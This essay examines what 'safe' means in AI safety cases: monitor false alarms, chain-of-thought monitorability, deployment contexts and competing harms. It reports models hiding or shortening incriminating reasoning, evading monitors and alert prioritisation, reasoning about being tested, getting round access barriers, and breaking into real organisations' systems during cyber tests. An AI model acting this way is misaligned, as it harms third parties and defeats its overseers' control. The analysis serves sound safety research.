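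According to Analog Devices, the IEC closed a related loophole in 2010 by adding a category of "no effect" failures, so that manufacturers couldn't raise the safe failure fraction by counting failures in circuits irrelevant to the safety function. False alarms still count as safe failures. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) conclude in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* that the fraction is an unnecessary concept.

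### When a false alarm hurts someone

Suppose a parent asks the assistant what to do after a child swallows drain cleaner, and the monitor blocks the answer because it mentions toxic chemicals. In IEC's terms, this is a safe failure even though the child may suffer a serious injury, because the safety function operated when it wasn't needed and nobody received instructions for making a weapon.

The problem also occurs in ordinary machinery. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and note that the IEC still counts such activations as safe failures. False alarms can also make people lose confidence in a protective device, and restarting equipment after an unnecessary shutdown has its own risks.

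A safety function is defined in terms of a specific hazardous event, so an author can keep the engineering vocabulary by naming that event every time. Blocking the answer about drain cleaner is a safe failure with respect to the spread of weapons instructions. If the company gives the assistant a second safety function, getting urgent medical information to users, the same block is a dangerous failure with respect to that function.

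The company might also choose a better safe state than silence. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* lists several kinds of "safe stop" for motors, one that cuts the power immediately and others that slow the motor first. Similarly, the monitor could replace a blocked medical answer with a poison centre's phone number.

Adding monitors can increase false alarms. Suppose the company uses three monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of urgent medical ones, and that their errors are independent. If any one monitor can block an answer, 0.1 per cent of dangerous answers get through, but 5.9 per cent of urgent medical answers are blocked. If two must agree, about 0.1 per cent of urgent medical answers are blocked, but 2.8 per cent of dangerous answers get through. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the same trade-off for shutdown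 valves. The company has to decide how much of each risk is tolerable, and saying that "the monitoring is safe" does not show what it decided.

A monitor can do harm by blocking things it shouldn't, and a model's refusal rate doesn't measure how often that happens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran these evaluations without system-level safeguards, so the results don't include anything a separate monitor would have blocked.

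Privacy needs separate treatment too. A monitor has to read conversations, and some of them will contain medical or financial secrets. Guide 51's definition of harm doesn't cover a loss of privacy, so an author who relies on it could truthfully claim that the monitor does no harm even if strangers read those secrets. To cover privacy, the author has to adopt a wider definition of harm and say so.

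### How much silence proves

When a protective device is silent, either nothing is wrong or the device has failed. Engineers therefore run periodic "proof tests" to find failures that the device's own diagnostics miss. The original device in the table has 10 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. If engineers test it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the device has failed at any given moment is about 4 per cent. With monthly tests, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. These figures assume perfect tests, but *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* also allows for failures that only a real emergency would reveal.

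Similar arithmetic applies to the assistant's monitor. Suppose that one answer in 100 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous answers and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If it doesn't flag an answer, the chance that the answer is dangerous falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the monitor flags only half of the dangerous answers, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the monitor is off, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

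OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned behaviour by severity from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, the only level 4 results have been false positives and artificial cases built to check the monitor. The artificial cases show that the monitor can detect such plans, which makes the lack of real detections stronger evidence that there were none, but only for plans that resemble the artificial ones.

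AI monitors differ from valves and gas detectors in two ways. First, the safe failure fraction concerns random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out, but an AI monitor that misses a dangerous answer has usually failed systematically. IEC distinguishes systematic failures from random ones because they have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and engineers can't predict them accurately from statistics. The monitor will probably miss similar answers until somebody changes it. Second, a malicious user can exploit these failures. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous answers might catch everything on nine subjects and nothing on a tenth, and a malicious user who discovers the tenth won't choose subjects at random. In 2025 IEC circulated a draft third edition of its definitions with new entries for artificial intelligence, but a monitor's failures will still usually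 be systematic under the new terms.

Unlike a gas leak, a model may also behave differently when it is being watched. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor built from a similar model may also share the watched model's blind spots.

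### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reading what a model writes as it reasons might reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it, which seems to avoid some of these problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe how researchers first asked models to think out loud because it improved their answers. The resulting text was of limited use for monitoring, since training had pushed the models to make everything they wrote look helpful and harmless.

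Developers reward newer reasoning models mainly for good final answers and usually don't grade the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that the models have learned to leave out of their answers. Models that cheated on tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor is software that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so the developer can block the response, replace it or examine it more closely.

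Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a limited number of layers for each piece of text, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must go through the written text, which serves as working memory. The second is that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to.

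If a dangerous task requires written reasoning and the monitor can understand that reasoning, innocent-looking text is fairly good evidence that the model isn't doing the task. Korbak and colleagues caution that even then, some of the incriminating reasoning may not appear in the text. If the task doesn't require written reasoning, the evidence is much weaker. They say that monitoring of this kind can still catch some misbehaviour, but they warn against "a false sense of safety".

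*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to find out what dangerous things a model can do without its written reasoning, and show that these aren't enough to cause a catastrophe. The claim about the monitor's silence would then depend on an inability claim about the model. The paper concludes that building a robust safety case this way still requires significant technical advances.

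The text can also become less useful as developers change their methods. Korbak and colleagues list several causes:

- With much more training on final answers alone, a model's reasoning may drift away from readable English.
- If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may write reasoning that looks good instead of the reasoning behind its answer.
- New designs may let models reason at length without writing anything down.

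Rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could leave the model's behaviour unchanged while destroying the evidence about it. The practice is especially tempting because the monitor would raise fewer alarms and users might feel more comfortable. Korbak and colleagues think some forms of training on reasoning might make models behave better, so they don't oppose all of it. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

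*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Clear text can still be a poor basis for monitoring if it leaves out important parts of that reasoning.

### Astra's reduced monitorability

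OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

In the main tests, Astra did a task and another model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI let the monitor see only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. The score rewarded the monitor for recognising a behaviour when it was present and for not reporting it when it was absent.

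When the monitor had only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. When the monitor had only the actions, it did better on Astra. That improvement is only partly reassuring, since in one test the monitor did better only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. When the monitor had both, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use, it generally did worse on Astra.

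OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent.

Astra can also do far more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Korbak and colleagues had warned that as models improved, fewer tasks would require them to write out their reasoning. Finding nothing suspicious in the written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of safety than before, even if the monitor reads it just as well.

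When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that require written reasoning, so the problem may be largely limited to tasks it can do without any. Protection also takes more than detection, because an accurate warning may come too late if it waits in a queue. OpenAI's internal system gives each problem a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. In a sabotage test, a very sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all the sabotage, but Astra had some success in keeping the internal system from giving it the highest priority.

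The cause of the change is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's new architecture had alarmed safety experts, who worried it would make models harder to control. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in a reply to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki quoted by Fortune, warned that other companies might go further with designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

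OpenAI still judged Astra fit for release, mainly because its tests indicated that Astra was better aligned than Sol. It calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an "additional layer of protection". The system card also says that monitoring is mainly valuable because it makes misbehaviour visible. A safety case like this would therefore rest mostly on the model's disposition, with the monitor as a backup and a source of evidence about that disposition.

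Some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned depends on the monitor. In a simulation of coding work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the models' written reasoning, so the lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that its reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour, or both. For example, if the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 per cent of Astra's, each model would have seriously misbehaved about 81 times.

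There is no direct evidence that detection fell that far, and other tests support OpenAI's conclusion without depending so heavily on written reasoning. In one test, the models met a barrier such as a denied-access message. Sol tried to get round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Because such attempts are visible in a model's actions, an auditor should give these results more weight than the count of flags when judging whether Astra is better aligned. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

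## What it means to call a deployment context safe

OpenAI wants evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but a safety case only has to cover the situations its author describes. That description can serve two purposes.

A deployment context can be a condition in a safety claim. "The model is safe" is short for something like "the model is safe when permitted users ask it questions on the company's website", and the claims about the data and the monitor carry the same condition. The context can also be what the author claims is safe, as in "the test environment is safe because it has no connection to the internet" or "the user group is safe because the company checked everyone in it".

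In Goal Structuring Notation, an author can attach a statement such as "all users are chemistry teachers" to a goal as context or make it a goal itself. The author has to support the statement with evidence only if it is a goal, so a safety case that uses it only as context may contain no evidence that it is true.

### When the argument goes in a circle

Suppose the company offers its online assistant only to chemistry teachers. The team that trains the model lets it answer detailed questions about toxic gases because it expects only teachers to ask them. The team that handles sign-ups accepts anyone who ticks a box marked "teacher" because it believes the model refuses anything dangerous. Each team then writes in the safety case that its own part, the model or the users, is safe given the other.

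Both statements can be true. If only teachers could sign up, a permissive model would do little harm, and if the model were strict, it would matter much less who signed up. But the model is permissive and anyone can sign up. "A if B" and "B if A" can both be true when A and B are both false, so together they don't support either A or B.

The word "safe" hides what each team relies on, which makes this circle hard to see. "The model refuses detailed questions about toxic gases" and "only teachers can sign up" are both false, and a tester could discover that in an afternoon. The company can break the circle with evidence for one of these claims that doesn't depend on the other. If it tightened the sign-up check and testers with false credentials couldn't get in, it could use that result to argue that the permissive model is safe for this group. It couldn't then use the model's safety as further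 evidence for the sign-up check.

A similar circular problem is harder to solve when developers test a new model's hacking ability. They usually run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox is safe only if the model can't get out of it, but developers are running the test because they don't yet know what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts a failure at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

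### Stating the context exactly

ISO/IEC define intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. They define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Standing on a ladder to change a light bulb is an intended use, and standing on its top step to reach further is a foreseeable misuse. For the online assistant, foreseeable misuse includes a teenager lying about their age and a permitted user sharing a password.

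In ISO/IEC's procedure, the supplier first identifies the likely users and anyone else the product affects, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards. ISO/IEC add that risks are often easier to control at work than at home, because employers can train people and require them to wear protective equipment.

ISO/IEC rank a safer design first among ways to reduce risk, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users, who might not follow it. Terms of use are information for users, so a company that calls its deployment context safe only because its terms forbid certain people from using the assistant is relying on the kind of measure they rank last.

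Engineers who build automated vehicles describe the setting with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It can specify road types, a geographic area, speed, weather and time of day. A driverless taxi might operate only in one city, below 60 kilometres per hour and never in snow. Testers use these limits to decide which conditions to cover, and the limits also determine when the vehicle must stop or hand over to a person. The engineers still have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as somebody switching the system on in a blizzard.

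### Why general-purpose models resist these tools

An operational design domain is hard to write for a product that is supposed to do almost anything. Habli calls the problem "under-specificity", a gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specifications used to build it. For a system with a narrow purpose, engineers can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and try to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. Habli writes that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context. This makes it harder to build in safety constraints and gather concrete evidence before deployment, when both are most effective.

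ISO/IEC's fallback for products without instructions doesn't help much with general-purpose models, because people use them for homework, contracts and medical worries, and new patterns of use appear after release. Foreseeable misuse is also very broad for a product that can write almost any text.

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can be more specific about the context. The company behind the online assistant, for example, knows its website and its permitted users. But Habli observes that such companies often lack enough access to the model and its training and testing data to assess the likelihood of harm accurately. So neither the developer, which may not understand the setting, nor the deploying company, which may not understand the model, can support the full claim alone.

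An operational design domain is also most useful when someone can check whether its conditions hold. A car can measure its speed and detect snow, but the assistant can't tell whether the person asking about toxic gases is a teacher or what they will do with the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor gave similar reasons for denying that safety is a property of a model.

Habli distinguishes five kinds of context around an AI system: other software, hardware, the physical environment, the people who use it, and social and political conditions, such as staff shortages that lead a hospital to rely too heavily on the system. He says context also extends "inward", because training and testing data contain biases and associations from the settings they came from. One of his examples is a model that recommends unsafe medication because its training data included promotional marketing material. This could happen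 even in a well-run clinic that meets every condition for where the system may be used.

Whoever writes the safety case needs to consider the clinic and the training data together, because the model's behaviour in the clinic depends partly on the settings it learned from. This applies even if the case covers advertising in the training data under the claim about data. Someone could argue that it belongs there and that calling it "context" is confusing, and that may be a tidier way to organise the case.

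### Three ways for a setting to be safe

A setting can lower risk in different ways, so "the context is safe" can have at least three meanings:

- The setting contains little to harm. A sandbox with only fictional companies in it and no outside connection gives a model nothing real to attack.
- People in the setting can limit the harm. A doctor who reviews an AI system's suggested diagnosis can reject a wrong one before the patient receives treatment.
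- Dangerous users can't get in. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some selected partners use models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work.

All three definitions refer to the risk from the system in use, as the focal view requires, but different changes can make them false. Somebody might connect the sandbox to the internet, the doctor might be too busy to check, or a criminal might steal a partner's password. Having a doctor with time to check isn't enough, since Habli also counts the doctor's capacity to detect bias in the system as part of the context.

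Keeping dangerous users out doesn't prevent mistakes by honest users or harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. Companies may also be tempted to treat people they know as vetted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A contract shows that someone has permission to use the model, but calling contractors a safe user group would require separate evidence that none of them would seek help with a biological weapon.

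### Test environments that were not isolated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests used fictional scenarios in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had assumed that the environments were simulations with no internet access, and its prompts told the models so. It discovered in July that internet access had been open, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

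The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic writes that running them this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The claim that the tests were safe therefore depended on their isolation, but neither company had enough evidence that they were isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have helped to check every route to the internet carefully beforehand and to watch the logs in real time.

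The tests were safe only as long as there was nothing real to attack, and that was no longer true once the test environments could reach the internet. Nobody was watching closely enough to limit the harm. The people running the tests were professionals, so the problem was not a failure to keep dangerous users out.

The mistake lasted for months. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January, which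 the first review had missed.

The four incidents involved only seven runs. An environment with an open connection can look just like a sealed one until a model tries to reach outside it, so a long series of uneventful tests was weak evidence of isolation.

If several developers' safety cases rely on one supplier's environment, a single such mistake could undermine them all. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that the companies blamed a misconfiguration.

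### How the models and a monitor judged the setting

In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems largely because they believed the systems were simulated, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it instead attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning about whether the setting was real and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It still considered a configuration error the proximate cause, and believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

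The researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

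Anthropic found no single root cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in one when uncertain. This would be an example of what Habli means by context extending inward.

Anthropic checked whether one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted. The monitor was supposed to judge whether the model's actions were acceptable in their setting, but it relied on the model's own description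 of that setting, which made its judgement circular, like the argument about the chemistry teachers.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones too. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now follows these rules itself and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

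- Verify the isolation of the environment before every evaluation.
- State the limits of the exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as facts about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it and alert a person if the model goes outside the limits.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because models often look for other routes when it isn't.
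- Have the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Verifying the isolation provides evidence for what was previously an assumption. The new wording helps because an instruction to stay off the internet still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, whereas a statement that there is no connection would then be false.

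The attempted breakout partly addresses the circularity in testing an unfamiliar model, because it tests the sandbox with the model that will be inside it. But the second sandbox needs its own evidence of security, and a stronger model could make the result out of date.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even at the lower rate, the safety of a test without the usual safeguards would depend heavily on its setting.

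### A setting that was open on purpose

An environment can match its description and still be unsafe if the description allows serious harm. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and had disabled some of their safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report acknowledges that the agents had not been told explicitly what was off limits online.

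According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agents didn't break out of AISI's sandboxes, although some of the prompts were misconfigured. In some runs, the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so making every task possible would not have prevented all of these cases. AISI knew that the agents could reach real systems, but it had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring of the test.

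Anthropic accepts that some tests need internet access. For its unreleased models, it plans to work with outside evaluators to determine whether those evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. An author who calls a test with internet access safe can't argue that there is nothing the model could harm, and would need evidence that people or software can intervene before harm occurs.

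## Whether avoiding harm is a single end

An author who promises that somebody can intervene before harm occurs still has to say what counts as harm. The focal reading depends on the answer, because it relates every sense of "safe" to freedom from intolerable risk of harm. Suppose the team that prepares the online assistant's training data is thinking of leaked medical histories, while the team that trains the model is thinking of mass death. Both teams define "safe" in terms of avoiding harm, but a true claim by one team may give no support to a claim by the other.

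### How "safety" came to cover more

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has come to cover many more harms since people began applying it to AI. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, and new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague at work.

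Fearnley and Habli take their baseline definition from safety science, which, like Guide 51, counts only harm to people's health, property and the environment. Health mainly means physical health, although severe psychological injury such as trauma also counts. They chose this baseline because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety science, because standards such as IEC 61508 use the definition, and because engineers broadly agree on what it means.

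Fearnley and Habli's evidence is largely statements by governments, researchers and other organisations. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. Other groups describe AI safety mainly as protecting humanity from AI that nobody can control. Fearnley and Habli count both systemic injustice and existential risk as new kinds of harm. To show that safety now also covers milder harms, they cite researchers who want safety tests to include offensive language and effects on users' emotional wellbeing.

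These statements show that people use the word very broadly. They are weaker evidence that its meaning changed over time, because the baseline comes from one community and many of the statements come from another. Existential risk is a doubtful example of such a change. Human extinction would harm human health on any definition, so only the loss of people's control over their future is a new kind of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also write that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". *Alignment and Safety, Part One* describes something closer to narrowing, in which "AI safety" has become shorthand for existential safety. However, Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports a review in which only a very small fraction of AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

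Fearnley and Habli name two benefits of the widening, though they don't judge whether it is good overall. It encourages developers to consider how different risks interact, including risks from people and institutions that a purely technical assessment would miss. It may also improve safety cases, because their authors have to say which of many possible harms the case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

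They list disputes within the field as one of the drawbacks. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination. Confusing safety with other good properties can also enable "safetywashing", in which people present general improvements in a model's capabilities as progress on safety.

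A broad concept of safety can improve safety cases by giving authors a reason to specify which harm they mean, but it also makes it easier to write "the training data are safe" without specifying one.

### Which harms to include

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very broad definition of AI safety, on which a research project counts if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms include bias, breaches of privacy and bioterrorism. The definition still excludes some ethical questions about AI, such as whether those who use it to exercise power do so legitimately.

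They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and one limited to the methods of safety engineering. They use conceptual engineering, which means looking for the concept that would best serve certain purposes, whatever people currently mean by the word. One purpose is to explain what existing research has in common. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text they learned from, so a definition that covered only the instructions would separate problems with a common cause.

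The other purpose is to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research community will do this better if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent than if it excludes some in advance. They reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that this work would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it doesn't deserve priority over other work.

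This is a good argument for an inclusive field, but a safety case may also require weighing different harms against each other. A field can contain research on privacy and on biological weapons without anyone deciding how many leaked medical records are as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic. Someone writing a safety case that covers both may have to decide this, because the case ends in a verdict on one system. Ranking research projects by merit requires a similar comparison, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't supply a scale for it.

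*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, January 2025), a draft with Habli among its ten authors, takes a narrower view. It would add psychological harm to the traditional list but leave out systemic harms such as the erosion of democracy. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers can't readily find them by testing what a system produces. Psychological harm is easier to assess, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological". The draft counts even temporary frustration as psychological harm, but a system that causes some psychological harm can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. The remaining harms would be a matter for "ethical AI".

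The draft's main objection to including systemic harms is that engineers lack methods for assessing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this and still want the field to research those harms. Someone writing a safety case could agree with both positions, but should then tell readers that the case omits some harms because they are hard to assess, and that this doesn't make them less important.

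### Different harms and different people

"Safe" can refer to different ends even when a safety case covers only two harms. Suppose the assistant's safety case covers the exposure of private information and the spread of weapons instructions. Each of the four components then needs a claim for each harm, for a total of eight. If the data team shows that the training data contain no medical records, and the other three teams show that their components help to stop weapons instructions, the author has four true claims that a component is "safe". But the argument is incomplete for both harms, because the claims cover only one component for privacy and three for weapons.

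The users whose secrets the assistant might leak and the strangers whom a nerve agent might kill are mostly different people, which weakens the comparison with health. A defender of a single end might note that doctors still speak of one thing, the patient's health, when a drug is good for the heart and bad for the kidneys. But the heart and the kidneys belong to the same patient, who can decide which risk to run.

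Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the values of "society", as if there were one answer for everyone. Habli says that people who judge a risk acceptable have to consider to whom it is acceptable, and in light of what other considerations. An average can hide differences in risk between users. Suppose that 1 per cent of the assistant's users have kidney disease, and that its advice about painkillers seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each year and nobody else. The average risk is one in a million per user a year, which a regulator might well tolerate, but users with kidney disease face 100 times that risk. Fearnley and Habli think that concern for vulnerable people helps to explain why milder harms now count, since an effect that is mild for most users can be serious for some.

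There is also more than one way to set the tolerable level. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) distinguishes fixing a level in advance from adopting whatever level the people exposed to the risk seem to accept. Aviation, rail and medicine fix a level, apparently because they treat people as passive potential victims. Road traffic has traditionally relied on what road users seem to accept. The assistant's users choose to use it, much as drivers choose to drive, but a stranger whom a weapon might kill has made no such choice. It is also debatable whether only people count. *Safe AI and Moral AI* defines safe AI as AI that doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans "and, perhaps, other sentient beings".

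### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. According to Habli, they treat unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and harm that somebody causes maliciously as a security event. A security event requires malice as well as intent, because a surgeon intends to cut the patient and may be justified. By this standard, an assistant that mistakenly tells a patient to take the wrong dose has a safety problem, and one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent has a security problem. The example safety case uses "safe" to mean protection from both.

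A 2015 study by Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that everyday language only partly matches the distinctions specialists make between terms for risk, safety and security, according to the abstract posted on barfblog.

Safety and security can require opposite designs. A door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape from a fire but also lets burglars in. But an attack can also cause the injuries that safety engineers try to prevent. Fearnley and Habli cite a 2013 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues whose title includes the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan fits the focal view, on which security would be one contribution to the safety of the whole. It is less convincing when a theft costs a company money but puts nobody at risk.

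Intent can be hard to assign when a model acts without a person's direction. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests. Nobody at Anthropic intended this, so the company could call the break-ins accidents, but to the organisations they were intrusions of the kind security teams try to stop. If one author covers only accidents and another covers only attacks by people, both could leave such cases out.

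### Low risk and little uncertainty

Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued in a 2006 article that safety is more than the antonym of risk. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, contends that the aim of reducing risk can't fully explain several important principles of safety engineering, and that an adequate concept of safety must also include reducing uncertainty. For example, engineers may design a beam to hold several times the expected load, partly in case their calculations are wrong. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, likewise notes that engineers use safe design strategies against hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

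Suppose that testers gave one version of the assistant a million prompts and counted 100 dangerous answers, then gave another version 10,000 prompts and counted one. The estimated risk is the same for both, at one dangerous answer per 10,000 prompts. However, a version whose true rate was four times as high would still give no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 prompts about 9 per cent of the time, so the second version could plausibly be much worse than it looks. More testing would reduce this uncertainty, but it would do less to reduce uncertainty about forms of misuse that nobody has thought to test.

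Habli instead keeps uncertainty out of the definition of safety, treating it as a matter of how confident people can be that the risk is acceptable. He regards a safety case as a way to communicate that confidence. The two approaches differ when a company runs more tests on an AI assistant, changes nothing else, and gets results as good as it expected. The assistant is no less likely to harm anyone, so on Habli's approach it is as safe as before and the company has better grounds for saying so, whereas on Möller's approach its safety has arguably improved.

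Low risk and low uncertainty can also conflict. The company might choose between an old monitor known from long use to miss 10 per cent of dangerous answers and a new one that missed 5 per cent in a small trial. The new monitor has the lower estimated risk, but the company is more certain of the old one's miss rate. Two teams could agree on all the results and still call different monitors "safer".

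Hansson argues that the concept of safety contains inconsistent demands. For instance, the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* notes that everyday language often implies absolute safety, which engineers can't deliver. A user who reads that an AI assistant is safe may therefore expect more than its safety case claims.

Everyday usage isn't uniform, though. Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also say one line is straighter than another, even though "straight" can mean perfectly straight.

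### Logging every conversation

The example system shows how two ends can conflict. Suppose a user who wants to make a nerve agent spreads the work over 30 conversations, none of which looks dangerous by itself. The assistant's monitor checks one answer at a time, so it blocks nothing. If the company logged every conversation and kept the logs for a year, software could compare them and detect the pattern.

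The logs would also contain what other users had told the assistant about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If 200,000 people used the assistant each year, and the logs had a 1 per cent annual chance of being stolen, an average of 2,000 people a year would lose their privacy. Logging would make the monitoring safer with respect to weapons but less safe with respect to privacy. If the company later trained a model on the logs, a claim that its training data contained no medical records would become false.

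Compromises help only partly. The company could keep only the conversations that the monitor flagged, which would protect most users' privacy, but the monitor flagged none of the 30. The company could instead delete the logs after a week, but a patient user could spread the work over several months.

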